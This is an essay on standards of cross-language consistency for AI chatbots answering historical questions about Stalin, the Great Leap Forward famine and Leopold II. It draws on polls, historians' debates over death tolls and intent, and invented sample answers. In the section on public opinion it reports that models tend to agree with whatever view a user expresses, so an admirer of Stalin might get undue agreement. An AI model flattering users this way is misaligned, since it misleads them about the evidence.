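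The Russian students looked quite different from the Russians in recent polls. Of the 214 students sampled, 55% were one of the two kinds of Idealist, 28% were Indifferents and 17% were Realists. This is consistent with the period, when far fewer Russians viewed Stalin positively than do now, though students may always have been more critical than their elders.

### Empire and its critics

Columbus and Churchill both scored well, with little disagreement between countries. The result for Columbus is surprising because the sample includes Mexico, Peru, Colombia and Argentina, where one might expect students to associate him with conquest. A few countries may have rated him lower on average, even though the intraclass correlation (ICC) across the 37 countries was low. The ratings also predate 2020, when protesters pulled down statues of Columbus in several American cities, so they may no longer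 hold.

Churchill's average rating of 4.62 on the seven-point scale has a similar weakness. It includes ratings from students in India, where many people hold him partly responsible for the Bengal famine of 1943, but a single average can't show how far Indian and British views differ. Respondents also gave one rating for the whole man, so the score doesn't separate opinions of his leadership in 1940 from opinions of his role in the famine.

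Leopold II is not on the list, which includes only political figures who were among the ten most often named in at least two countries when earlier surveys asked people for important figures in world history. That rule favors conquerors and war leaders with worldwide fame over a king whose victims lived in one colony and whose admirers lived in one small country. The 37 countries include Belgium but not the Democratic Republic of the Congo or any other country on the African mainland south of the Sahara, so the averages exclude people there whose grandparents lived under colonial rule.

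No pollster seems to have asked Belgians and Congolese the same question about Leopold. Such a poll would have to ask separately about his building projects and his rule in the Congo, since asking whether he was an "outstanding" king would repeat the problem with Levada's question. It would also need a "don't know" option, because some respondents in either country may know little about him.

### Speakers of a language are not a public

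Polls sample people by country, but a chatbot's only clue to a user's country is the language of the prompt. The World History Survey shows that opinion can differ widely between countries with the same main language. The table gives the share of Political Realists in such countries.

| Language | Share of Political Realists |
|---|---|
| Chinese | China 82%, Taiwan 15% |
| Spanish | Mexico 29%, Colombia 18%, Argentina 8%, Peru 8%, Spain 2% |
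| Portuguese | Brazil 13%, Portugal 4% |
| English | United Kingdom 8%, New Zealand 7%, Australia 3%, United States 0% |
| German | Austria 2%, Germany 1% |

"The view of the speakers" is at least a workable idea for German, but not for Chinese, because the difference between China and Taiwan is larger than the difference between Taiwan and any European country in the survey. A model might use simplified or traditional characters as a clue to where the user lives, but Singapore also uses simplified characters, and only 10% of its students were Political Realists.

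Russian raises the problem most sharply for Stalin. People speak it in Russia, in Ukraine and in Kazakhstan, which had its own famine under his rule. Suppose that Russian-language questions came only from Russia and Ukraine, and that Russian speakers in Ukraine felt as other Ukrainians do. If w is the share of users in Russia, the share of all users with a positive view of Stalin would be

59w + 3(1 − w) percent

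With w = 0.95 the result is about 56%, and with w = 0.7 it is about 42%. The result falls below 50% once Ukrainians make up more than about 16% of the users. The polls don't show which value of w to use. A developer could count native speakers, everyone able to speak the language, or the people who use the product, and each choice might give a different "Russian" opinion of Stalin.

In November 2021, 45% of Georgians agreed that a patriot should be proud of Stalin's Georgian origin, according to DOSH's *The percentage of citizens proud of Stalin has decreased in Georgia*. A later survey put the figure at 37%. The question is about patriotic pride, and someone could agree with it while thinking that Stalin ruined the Soviet Union. A model that took the 45% as approval of his rule would misreport Georgian opinion even in Georgian, which almost only Georgians speak.

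French is harder still, because the two publics that matter most for Leopold II are in Belgium, where he was king, and the Congo, which he colonized. The Congo has roughly nine times as many people as Belgium, so even if only a minority of Congolese speak French, they could easily outnumber Belgium's French speakers. A standard based on the number of speakers would then favor Congolese opinion. If it were based on chatbot users instead, it might favor opinion in Belgium or, more likely, in France, which has far more French speakers online than Belgium but no national memory of Leopold as either a builder or an oppressor.

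## What historians agree on and where agreement ends

Historians can establish, at least roughly, how many people the Soviet political police shot in 1938, which an opinion poll can't do. A model that kept to their findings would give the same number in Russian and in Ukrainian. But historians have also agreed on falsehoods, sometimes because a government left them little choice, so it matters how they came to agree.

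### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argues in *Consensus and Historiographic Knowledge* (2004) that agreement among historians indicates knowledge if nobody coerced them, their backgrounds vary, and the group is large enough.

The reasoning compares explanations. People may share a belief because it is true, or because they share a bias, an employer or a fear. When historians of different nations, religions and politics reach the same conclusion, few biases could explain it, and knowledge becomes the best explanation. One can write this as a ratio:

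weight of agreement = P(they agree if the claim is true) / P(they agree if the claim is false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that varied historians who are free to disagree would agree on a true claim 80% of the time and on a false one 5% of the time. Their agreement is strong evidence because it is 16 times as likely if the claim is true. If a censor requires the claim, they will nearly always agree whether it is true or false, so their agreement is almost no evidence.

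Tucker sets no minimum number of people for a consensus, but in a passage quoted in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus* (Godfrey, 2025), he considers hundreds in different places and institutions usually enough. Four scientists who agree are not enough, because they might be a professor, her assistant, her former student and a junior colleague who needs her vote for tenure. When only a handful of people know a subject, they may well be right, but an outsider has to follow their reasoning rather than rely on how many agree.

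The group doesn't have to be unanimous. Tucker discounts dissenters who share an obvious bias, such as creationists, almost all of whom are American Protestants. A reader replied to Godfrey that this doesn't settle the dispute, because people will then argue about whether a claim's supporters pass the test. That is a real problem in the debate over the famine in Ukraine, where each side can accuse the other of national bias. It seems safer to look for claims that historians accept even though their country, party or earlier work would incline them to reject those claims.

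Historians' sources also have to be independent. Tucker (2020), in *Philosophy of Historiography*, imagines two diners who each make an unreliable guess at a restaurant's phone number. If they give the same seven digits without conferring, the number is very probably right, because two wrong guesses would rarely match among ten million possibilities. If one copied the other, the second answer adds no evidence. Training data for language models often contain such copies. The scripted articles that Waight and colleagues found across the Chinese web count as one source, however many sites reprinted them.

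### Historians under a censor

Tucker's most extreme example of a corrupted profession is German academia, which had been excellent before the Nazis took power. Under Nazi rule, its members rejected relativity and replaced serious history with racist fantasies.

In the Soviet Union, pressure on historians began early. *Marxists versus Non-Marxists*, a study of the 1920s, describes a Society of Marxist Historians whose leader, Pokrovskii, saw it as a way to intimidate opponents as well as win them over. Much later, a few Moscow scholars, including Zemskov, gained access to secret records of the camps. *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) reports that the authorities didn't let them cite the files properly. Other historians therefore could not check their findings.

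Historians working under censorship can agree on something true, but their agreement is not evidence for it. Soviet historians agreed that Germany invaded in June 1941, and German, British and Soviet records show that it did. The same caution applies to agreement among historians in Russia and China today, where laws punish some statements about the past. Findings that contradict the official line deserve more weight, because the people who published them had good reasons not to.

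### Stalin's executions and camps

Before the Soviet archives opened, Western historians estimated the scale of Stalin's terror from memoirs, rumours and census data. They split into two camps. One accused the other of inflating the numbers and was accused in turn of defending Stalin. Getty and colleagues, working in the United States, France and Russia, later published figures from the police archives. The table compares these figures with the estimates the British historian Robert Conquest published in 1990.

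| | Conquest | Archives |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests, 1937–38 | 7–8 million | about 2.5 million |
| People in prisons and camps, 1938 | about 8 million | 2.0 million |
| Deaths in the camps, 1937–38 | 2 million | 160,084 |
| Executions, 1937–38 | 1 million | 681,692 |
| People in the camps, 1952 | 12 million | 2.5 million |

Conquest's estimate of executions was fairly close to the archival figure, but his estimate of camp deaths was far too high. The archival figure for camp deaths also includes deaths in labour colonies and prisons, so he overestimated camp deaths by even more than the table shows.

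The exact-looking number of executions covers only cases that the political police handled. Ellman (2002) explains in *Soviet Repression Statistics* why total deaths from repression in those two years must be higher. Recorded executions, about 150,000 registered deaths in custody and a small number of other shootings add up to 834,000. But the records omit some police killings, and camp officials released prisoners who were about to die, so their deaths were not counted. Ellman therefore considers 950,000 a reasonable minimum.

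For the maximum, he assumes 850,000 police killings, 200,000 deaths in custody and 5,000 others. He also supposes that a quarter of the 644,000 prisoners released in 1937 and 1938 had died by the end of 1938:

850,000 + 200,000 + 5,000 + 161,000 = 1,216,000

This gives a range of 950,000 to 1.2 million. Conquest continued to suggest two to three million, but Ellman finds Conquest's sources weak; one is a newspaper article.

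Rosefielde (1997) concluded from population data that Stalin killed at least 5.2 million people between 1927 and 1938, and probably about 10 million. This seems to contradict Ellman because it includes deaths from the famine and from collectivisation, the forced merger of peasant farms. Ellman also accepts about 10 million excess deaths between 1926 and 1939. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call a famine death a killing.

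Stalin's personal role in the executions is well documented. In 1937 and 1938 he signed 357 lists naming more than 40,000 people, about 90% of whom were shot, according to *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited* (Ellman, 2007). Historians agree that he was responsible for the Terror, so a model that treated this as an open question in any language would be wrong.

### Intent in the Soviet famine

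Historians also agree on the outline of the famine. The state took grain by force after poor harvests, stopped peasants from leaving the worst-hit regions, kept exporting grain and didn't ask for foreign help. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) puts the death toll at about seven million, about 40% of it in Ukraine. Ellman cites lower figures of 3.2 million deaths in Ukraine and about 5.7 million in total.

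The main dispute is over intent. Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33*, found no evidence, direct or indirect, that Stalin set out to starve the peasants. They point to secret decisions by the Politburo, the party's top leadership, which cut the grain quota for Ukraine's peasant farms in several steps from 5.83 to 3.77 million tons. Between February and July 1933, the Politburo also issued at least 35 decisions to send small amounts of food to the countryside. Ukraine's party leader wrote to Stalin asking for more grain, which he would hardly have done if he had known Stalin wanted the peasants to starve. Even so, Davies and Wheatcroft call Stalin's conduct a "crime of omission".

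Ellman replies that the relief was too little and too late. He thinks Stalin wanted the peasants he saw as counter-revolutionaries or idlers to die, but doesn't consider this the main cause of the famine. He also argues that Davies and Wheatcroft define intent too narrowly. Under English law, a jury may infer that someone intended a death if it was a natural consequence of their act and they foresaw it. In January 1933, the government banned peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus. By 20 March, officials had caught 225,000 people and sent 87% of them home. Stalin almost certainly foresaw what would happen to people forced back into starving villages.

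In an earlier article, Ellman had also cited Viktor Danilov, a leading Russian historian of the peasantry, as an authority. Davies and Wheatcroft had worked with Danilov for decades and admired him, but they recall that he once misread archival figures and believed the state held 4.53 million tons of grain in July 1933. The real figure was at most 2 million. For a time his mistake played a substantial part in the debate about whether Stalin had organised the famine. This supports Tucker's condition about size, since one eminent historian can mislead many others.

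Markevich and colleagues studied the question statistically, using data from provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Among provinces that produced the same amount of grain in 1932, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had higher mortality in 1933, and the state had taken more of their grain. The pattern also appeared outside Ukraine. The researchers estimate that 92% fewer people in Ukraine would have died in the famine if ethnic Ukrainians had died at the same rate as others. They had no death records by ethnicity, so they inferred the difference in death rates by comparing provinces with different ethnic makeups.

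They also calculate that Ukraine grew enough grain in 1932 to feed itself, whereas Davies and Wheatcroft describe a severe shortage across the Soviet Union. These results make it hard to attribute Ukraine's losses to weather or to a policy that treated all peasants alike. But a policy can be biased against Ukrainians without being intended to kill them, and nobody has found a document in which Stalin orders a famine.

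The two sides are closer than their public quarrel suggests. Conquest, once the best-known supporter of the view that Stalin caused the famine deliberately, told Davies and Wheatcroft in 2003 that he did not believe Stalin had "purposely inflicted" it. He argued that Stalin could have prevented the famine but put other interests first. Ellman describes the remaining disagreement as being over whether, in criminal law terms, Stalin committed mass manslaughter or mass murder. A chatbot would therefore misrepresent the debate, in any language, if it presented it as a choice between guilt and innocence.

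Whether the famine was genocide also depends on the definition. The United Nations convention covers acts intended to destroy a national group "in whole or in part". Very roughly a tenth of Ukraine's population died, which a layperson might well count as a part. But Ellman notes that in 2001 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required an intent to destroy a distinct part of the group, rather than many individuals within it. Two historians could therefore interpret every document the same way and still disagree about whether the famine was genocide. When the answer key used by Ulloa and colleagues marks "genocide" as correct, it tests a model's choice of definition as well as its knowledge.

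Historians can't determine from archives how to weigh Soviet industry or the victory of 1945 against these deaths. R. W. Davies described the period as a "paradoxical combination of enthusiasm and achievement with vicious repression and waste", without saying which outweighs the other (quoted in Siegelbaum 2024, *Soviet Inflection Points*).

Evidence can still inform the judgment. If the Soviet Union could have industrialised without forced collectivisation, it is much harder to defend the deaths as necessary for progress. Siegelbaum asks whether Stalin could have moved more slowly and with less coercion. Davies and Wheatcroft doubt that the country could have industrialised under the market-based policy of the 1920s in the circumstances, but they also consider Stalin's plans unworkable and wasteful. Economic models can't easily settle the question. Markevich and colleagues mention one that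 estimates the effects of early Soviet industrial policy but leaves out losses from the famine for lack of data.

### Mao's famine and the party's verdict

The Great Leap Forward, which Mao launched in 1958 to industrialise China rapidly, led to the deadliest famine of the twentieth century. Local officials reported invented harvests, and the state took grain based on those reports. China exported about four million tons of grain in 1959 while villagers starved. Mao dismissed Peng Dehuai for criticising the policy that summer, and the next year was the worst of the famine. Historians outside Communist Party control broadly agree on all this.

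Historians agree less about how many people died in China's famine of 1958 to 1961. The official death rate rose from 10.8 per thousand in 1957 to 25.4 in 1960, and the official rates imply about 15 million excess deaths during the famine. Most independent estimates are higher, because many deaths went unrecorded. The demographer Peng Xizhe estimated 23 million, and Basil Ashton and colleagues estimated 30 million. Cao Shuji, a historian in Shanghai, estimated 32.5 million from local chronicles. Yang Jisheng, a retired journalist from the state news agency, estimated 36 million. Frank Dikötter, a Dutch historian, used party archives to argue for at least 45 million.

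Part of the spread comes from what each author considers a normal death rate:

excess deaths = population × (actual death rate − normal death rate)

China had about 660 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate from 10 to 15 per thousand lowers the estimate of excess deaths by 3.3 million a year, or about 13 million over four years. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda criticised Dikötter for assuming a rate of 10, which is very low for a poor country in the 1950s. If a model gives only the highest or lowest estimate, the user can't see how much it depends on the assumed rate.

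Cao and Yang lived in mainland China and published their books in Hong Kong. Their totals are close to those of demographers abroad, and this agreement carries some weight because Cao and Yang risked more than foreign historians did.

Historians also dispute what Mao intended. Dikötter quotes him as saying in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Another historian, Anthony Garnaut, accepts the wording but argues that Mao was using a figure of speech about cutting the number of industrial projects. The word "genocide" comes up much less often for China than for Ukraine. Markevich and colleagues note that mortality in China differed little by ethnicity, and that the leadership's own rural strongholds suffered badly.

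The Chinese Communist Party gave its official judgment of Mao in a resolution on party history that the Central Committee adopted in June 1981. The resolution says that "his merits are primary and his errors secondary". It calls the Cultural Revolution the worst setback since 1949 and holds Mao chiefly responsible for it. It blames the hardship between 1959 and 1961 on mistaken policies, natural disasters and the Soviet Union's cancellation of contracts, and mentions "serious losses" without giving a number of deaths.

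The resolution fails Tucker's first condition because the party that adopted it also controls what Chinese historians may publish. Its admissions are better evidence than its praise, since the party had a strong interest in protecting its founder. Historians could accept all its facts and still reject its ranking of his merits above his errors. A model can accurately report in any language that this is the party's verdict. If it states the verdict as its own only in Chinese, it presents the same judgment as fact to Chinese-language users and as the party's opinion to everyone else.

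### The Congo without a census

Historians know much more about the methods of Leopold II's rule in the Congo Free State than about the number of its victims. In 1904, Roger Casement, a British consul, reported on the hostage-taking and killing that enforced the rubber quotas. A commission with a Belgian, an Italian and a Swiss member heard Congolese witnesses and confirmed much of the case against Leopold's administration in 1905. Its findings are especially strong evidence because Leopold had appointed its members himself, while his defenders could dismiss Casement as the agent of a rival empire.

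The population loss is far less certain. Nobody had counted the inhabitants when Leopold took power in 1885, and the first usable estimates, of around 10 million, date from the 1920s. The loss is the difference between the two populations, so any error in the guess for 1885 causes an equal error in the loss. The American journalist Adam Hochschild accepted an old estimate that the population had halved, which implies a loss of about 10 million. The Congolese historian Isidore Ndaywel è Nziem once suggested 13 million. The Belgian demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson worked backwards from later population data and estimated a decline of roughly one to five million.

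These figures include deaths from hunger and from diseases such as sleeping sickness, and they reflect a fall in births, so they aren't counts of murders. An answer that says Leopold "killed 10 million people" therefore uses a high estimate and misleadingly describes all of it as killing. Few people have studied these numbers in detail, so readers have to judge the estimates by their assumptions rather than by how many people support them. Leopold also had many of the state's records burned before Belgium took over the colony in 1908, so the range of estimates may never narrow as it did for Stalin's executions.

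In 2021, ten experts, among them Belgian and Congolese historians, delivered a report of nearly 700 pages to a special commission of Belgium's parliament. It treats violence and racism as part of how colonial rule worked rather than as the misconduct of a few agents. The commission nevertheless broke up in December 2022 without agreeing on recommendations, mainly because the parties disagreed about whether Belgium should apologize to the Congolese.

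Leopold II's reputation as the "builder king" poses a similar problem. Money from the Congo helped pay for monuments in Belgium, including the arch in Brussels's Cinquantenaire park. An answer that lists the buildings as Leopold's achievement and the Congo as his crime leaves out this connection. Historians can establish where the money came from, but not how much credit he deserves for the arch.

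### Whether historians should give verdicts

E. H. Carr, a British historian of the Soviet Union, argued in *What Is History?* (1961) that historians should judge institutions and policies rather than condemn individuals. He thought that condemning one man could excuse everyone else, as when Germans blamed Hitler's wickedness and avoided asking about the society that had produced him. He also pointed out that historians seldom conclude that Britain should not have industrialised, although many people suffered for it. His own history of Soviet Russia stopped in 1929, as Siegelbaum notes, so he never had to give a full account of the collectivisation and terror that would have tested his view most severely.

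The philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended moral judgment in *Historical Inevitability* (1954). He argued that people make choices, so others can hold them responsible, and that the ordinary language of history already expresses praise and blame. Berlin compared four true statements about Nazi rule: the country was depopulated, millions died, millions were killed, and millions were massacred. The last is the harshest and also the most accurate, because it tells the reader most about what happened. A model that chose the mildest wording in one language to stay neutral would therefore be less informative in that language.

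Ellman and his opponents disagree in the same way over the verb "steal." Davies and Wheatcroft write of peasants "stealing" grain, as Soviet law did. Ellman objects that the peasants had sown, weeded and harvested the grain, and that many of them saw the officials as the thieves. His alternative, "informal acquisition," is no more neutral, because it makes a desperate act sound like a business arrangement.

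The British historian Donald Bloxham argued in *History and Morality* (2020) that historians can't keep such evaluations out of their work and should make them openly and defend them. Getty and colleagues, for example, say they will deal only with the numbers, but in the same paragraph they write that "destruction of people can have no pros and cons". Readers can check the figures whether or not they share that judgment.

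In the introduction to *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), Tucker similarly separates knowledge from interpretation, which includes value judgments and decisions about what deserves a mention. Two historians may agree on the causes and effects of the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, while one welcomes greater economic security and the other regrets the growth of the state. They will also emphasise different facts. A review of the book rejects such a sharp separation, and Berlin's four statements show why, since a word like "massacred" both describes and judges. But the distinction still works for many whole claims. For example, historians can count execution orders without first deciding whether Stalin was good for the country.

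Historians have established some causes as well as events. Tucker points out that they still can't tell whether Jan Masaryk, the Czechoslovak foreign minister, killed himself in 1948 or was murdered. But they do know that the economic crisis of the 1930s helped the Nazis to power, so a model has no reason to treat every causal claim as a matter of opinion.

### What a model can take from historians

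Historians can agree on the main events, the orders that leaders signed, the plausible ranges of deaths and what the positions are in each open dispute. A model's account of these should not depend on the language of the query, and it should give the whole range of deaths rather than a single number from it. A model that gave 950,000 deaths for 1937–38 in Russian and 1.2 million in Ukrainian would stay within Ellman's range both times, but each user would see only one end of it.

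Tucker argues in his chapter *Historiographic Opinion* that when free historians from varied backgrounds still disagree, the best explanation is that they lack knowledge. Stalin's intent in the famine is such a case, so a model should call it disputed in every language and name the evidence on each side. It should not call the deaths themselves disputed because historians disagree about intent.

Agreement among historians can't settle how much weight to give industrial growth or military victory against mass killing. If surveyed, nearly all historians might condemn Stalin, and their opinion would be worth hearing because they know what he did. But archival training gives them no special method for weighing such gains against the deaths.

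Critics in Moscow or Beijing could object that this consensus is national, because so much of the international literature is in English. Tucker discusses a version of this objection, the philosopher W. H. Walsh's claim in the 1960s that all of Britain's first-class historians shared liberal views. Tucker's counterexamples are three British Marxists, Eric Hobsbawm, E. P. Thompson and Christopher Hill, who agreed with liberal colleagues on many facts but interpreted them differently.

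That reply covers only Britain, but the evidence on all three rulers also comes from outside the English-speaking world. Zemskov was Russian, and Cao and Yang worked in China. Jules Marchal, a Belgian diplomat, published archival studies of Leopold's Congo in Dutch in the 1980s, years before Hochschild's book made the subject famous among English readers.

Historians' choice of subjects seems a more likely source of slant. Siegelbaum complains that the debate over genocide in Ukraine nearly overwhelmed the study of collectivisation elsewhere. Between 1 and 1.5 million people, mostly ethnic Kazakhs, died of famine in Kazakhstan, but Markevich and colleagues had to leave them out of their analysis because no reliable mortality data exist. A model that follows the literature closely may therefore give little information about the Kazakh famine, even when asked about Stalin in Kazakh.

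## Candidate standards of consistency, tested on cases

Historians can supply most of the facts for an answer about Stalin, but their work doesn't tell a developer how far the Russian and Ukrainian answers may differ from each other. That takes a standard of consistency, and there are at least five candidates:

- Identical answers: the model says the same thing in every language.
- Public opinion: the model gives the view of the public that speaks the language.
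- Local law: the model gives the answer that the law or the authorities require.
- A shared core: facts, responsibility and the range of verdicts stay the same in every language. Examples, detail and order may vary, and the model attributes any national view to the people who hold it.
- Diversity between models: each model may take its own side, as long as users can choose among many.

Three questions help to compare these standards: whether Stalin was good for Russia, asked in Russian, Ukrainian and English; how many people died in the Great Leap Forward, asked in Chinese and English; and whether Leopold II was a great king, asked in French by users in Brussels and Kinshasa. All the sample answers below are invented.

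### Why neutrality doesn't settle the matter

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no system can fully meet the simpler standard of neutrality, because a moderate position is still a position and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. A model that declined to judge Leopold, for example, would not change the view of a reader who already thought of him as the "builder king".

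Neutrality also has several meanings. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect was impossible, according to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025). Suppose a model gives the same account of the Terror in Russian and Ukrainian. The procedure is neutral, and the developer's aim may be too. But the account will probably change more minds in Russia, where most people view Stalin favorably, than in Ukraine, where hardly anyone does. The developer would have to write two different accounts to equalize the effect.

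Fisher and colleagues therefore describe eight approximations, including treating all users alike, mirroring each user's bias, presenting every reasonable view, and relying on a variety of biased systems. These correspond roughly to all the standards above except local law, and each has drawbacks.

### Identical answers

What Stalin did doesn't depend on the language of the question. Someone who grew up speaking Russian and Ukrainian could reasonably expect the same account in both languages. Identical answers are also easy to check, since a translator can compare two texts without a historian's help. Some models can come close to giving them, as GPT-5.4 did in Barmettler's referendum test.

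Under this standard, the model might say in all three languages: "Stalin industrialised the country and led it to victory over Germany, but his government killed millions of its own people. He did Russia far more harm than good." It might put the deaths in the Great Leap Forward at 30 million in both Chinese and English, and tell users in both Brussels and Kinshasa that Leopold was not a great king. But it would meet the standard equally well by saying everywhere that Stalin was good for Russia, that 15 million people died in the Great Leap Forward and that Leopold was a great king. Someone has to choose the content, and if nobody does so deliberately, most of it will probably come from English text.

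This may already be happening. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on several cultural values in English and Chinese, and found no significant difference between the languages for most values and models. It calls this potentially concerning because the models may be giving everyone a common profile whatever their background. But the test may have missed a real difference, and a common profile need not be an English one.

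*Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a correct translation can turn a true sentence into a false one. In a survey it cites, people read about someone who had never skied but had studied skiing in textbooks and videos. Among Japanese speakers, 68% said this person knew how to ski, compared with 19% of English speakers. When the story was about someone who could suddenly sing well by artificial means, without any training, 17% of Japanese speakers and 79% of English speakers said the person knew how to sing.

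Mizumoto and colleagues tested four chatbots on stories like these in 2024. ChatGPT mostly gave the same answers in both languages, whereas Microsoft's Copilot, built on the same GPT-4o model, mostly matched the speakers of each language. The researchers, who asked each question only five or ten times, suspect that the two companies trained for different goals. ChatGPT said no to both the skiing and the singing story in both languages, disagreeing with most Japanese speakers about skiing and with most English speakers about singing, so it wasn't simply applying the English view to both languages.

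Historical terms such as *golod* and *Holodomor* can cause the same trouble, however exactly the rest of the two answers match.

A supporter of identical answers could reply that the model should combine what it knows in several languages and give everyone the result. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of what 18 open models know about myths from different cultures, offers some support. Models' correctness on an item in English was only weakly correlated with their correctness in the culture's own language (0.29 on average, compared with 0.57 between different wordings in one language). Combining the languages recovered more correct answers, though it did not produce a strict consensus between them. A combined answer about the famine could therefore contain more facts than an English one, but combining facts doesn't determine which verdict everyone should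 get.

### Public opinion

The case for following public opinion starts with respect for the user. If a community has its own view of its past, it is not obvious why a company in California should overrule that view.

Experts disagree about a similar question in medicine. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a chatbot's medical answers should be the same in every language or reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language of the question. At least three-quarters of the anthropologists in each country favored adapting the answers. Medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany favored the same answer in every language, while 57% in the United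 States favored adaptation. Bui and colleagues found no study that had tested which approach serves users better.

They also point out that some medical knowledge is the same everywhere, such as how a drug acts in the body, while screening guidelines differ between countries, and a patient needs the one that applies where they live. The number of people shot in 1938 doesn't depend on where the reader lives, so there is no equivalent reason to adapt it. The argument for adaptation is therefore more plausible for verdicts on Stalin than for facts about him.

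A model could follow public opinion either by giving everyone the majority view or by giving each answer as often as the public does. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls the second approach *distributional pluralism*. It is part of *pluralistic alignment*, the study of how models can represent people who disagree.

Under distributional pluralism, a model would choose its answer about Stalin at random, in proportion to public opinion. Based on the latest polls, about 59 of every 100 people asking in Russian would be told that he was good for Russia, compared with only about three of every 100 asking in Ukrainian. The developer would have to choose whose opinion counts in English, because large populations on several continents speak it.

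On the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese answer might blame the "three difficult years" on mistakes and bad weather, as many mainland readers probably learned at school, and give no death toll. The English answer would have to give whatever death toll English speakers believe, if they have one in mind. On Leopold, the model would rely on the same body of French-speaking opinion to answer users in both Brussels and Kinshasa.

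The lottery represents disagreement across all users but hides it from each of them. A Russian user who reads praise of Stalin doesn't learn that the next person read criticism. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that this defeats the purpose of pluralism, which is to keep disagreement visible within a conversation. The paper adds that models already tend to agree with whatever view a user expresses. Someone who says they admire Stalin could therefore get more agreement than the polls would justify.

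A model can also match the average opinion of a language's speakers without representing any group of them correctly. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the overall figure of 50%. If the groups were French speakers in Belgium and in the Congo, the model could give each the other's opinion of Leopold and still match the average for French speakers.

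Something similar may happen in Arabic. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compared models' answers for 14 Arabic-speaking countries and found that the models were less sensitive to national differences when prompted in Arabic than in English. They gave the same answer for all 14 countries on 66.5% of questions in Arabic and 46.5% in English, although surveys show that people in these countries differ.

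A developer could respond by letting users name the perspective they want, so that someone in Kinshasa could ask how Congolese people see Leopold and get an answer labelled as a Congolese view. Sorensen and colleagues call this *steerable pluralism* and warn that it can reduce a group to a stereotype. This removes the need to infer the user's location. But it gives up the standard, because the model provides a national view only on request and still needs a default answer for everyone who simply asks about Leopold.

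### Local law

One argument for following local laws is practical, since users can't learn about Stalin from a chatbot that a court has blocked. Another is democratic, since elected parliaments passed some of these laws. Belgium, for example, bans Holocaust denial, and few people would want a chatbot to ignore that ban for the sake of consistency.

On Stalin, the Russian answer could mention the Terror but would have to avoid equating Soviet and Nazi conduct in the war. The Ukrainian answer would have to comply with a 2006 law that recognises the Holodomor as genocide and declares public denial of it unlawful. The English answer could follow the law of almost any country. Neither Russian nor Ukrainian law seems to address whether Stalin was good for Russia, so the model would still need another standard to answer that question.

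The Great Leap Forward shows the effect more clearly. The model's answer in Chinese would be, "Mistaken policies, natural disasters and the Soviet Union's cancellation of contracts caused serious losses between 1959 and 1961." Its answer in English would give a death toll of 15 to 45 million. The standard gives almost no guidance on Leopold, because neither Belgium nor the Congo seems to require a verdict on him.

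Governments have an interest in how their own past looks, so the answers they require need the most checking. The standard also treats good and bad laws alike. Belgium's ban on Holocaust denial protects a well-established fact, while Turkey's ban on insulting Atatürk can punish historians for their judgments.

A more modest version would let local law determine what a model leaves out but not what it asserts. The model would answer as it does elsewhere, omit what is illegal in the user's country, and say that it has done so, as OpenAI promises for ChatGPT. A user in Moscow would at least know that something was missing. This works only where the authorities allow the notice. It also fails if the developer has trained the approved answer into the model, because then there may be no fuller answer to cut.

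### A shared core

This standard separates what should stay the same from what may change. On Stalin, the model would say in all three languages:

"Under Stalin, the Soviet Union industrialized and defeated Nazi Germany. The political police recorded 681,692 executions in 1937–38, and Stalin personally approved many of them. About 5.7 to 7 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. His government's policies were a major cause, but historians disagree about whether he meant people to die. Most Russians now view him favorably, but hardly any Ukrainians do. Whether industry and victory could make up for these deaths is a moral question, and many people would say nothing could."

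The Russian version could add the killing ground at Butovo, outside Moscow, where the police buried more than 20,000 victims. The Ukrainian version could describe the January 1933 order that stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine. The English version might have to explain what collectivisation was.

On the Great Leap Forward, both versions would read: "Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million, based on official death rates, to at least 45 million. Most independent estimates are above 20 million. The estimates differ because they include different numbers of unrecorded deaths and assume different normal death rates. The Communist Party's 1981 resolution mentions serious losses but gives no number."

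For Leopold, the answer in French might be: "He was a powerful king, and many Belgians remember him for his buildings, some of which were partly paid for with money from the Congo. His agents there took hostages and mutilated and killed people to collect rubber. Estimates of the population decline range from about one million to 13 million, and include deaths from disease and a drop in births. There is a case for calling him great in the sense of influential, but his record in the Congo counts heavily against calling him great in the sense of admirable."

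This standard is easier than the others to apply in a language that two publics share. The answer doesn't depend on whether the user is in Brussels or Kinshasa, because either would learn about both the buildings and the rubber.

Deciding which views belong in the core is harder. Sorensen and colleagues use the term *Overton pluralism* for presenting the whole range of reasonable answers, after the "Overton window" of ideas that a public considers acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it. By the second criterion, the claim that bad weather alone caused the famine could count as reasonable wherever enough people believed it.

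English Wikipedia has a stricter rule, *due weight*. Articles should represent significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of how many members of the public hold them. The claim about the weather would therefore get little or no space even if a majority believed it. The shared core needs something like due weight for facts and causes.

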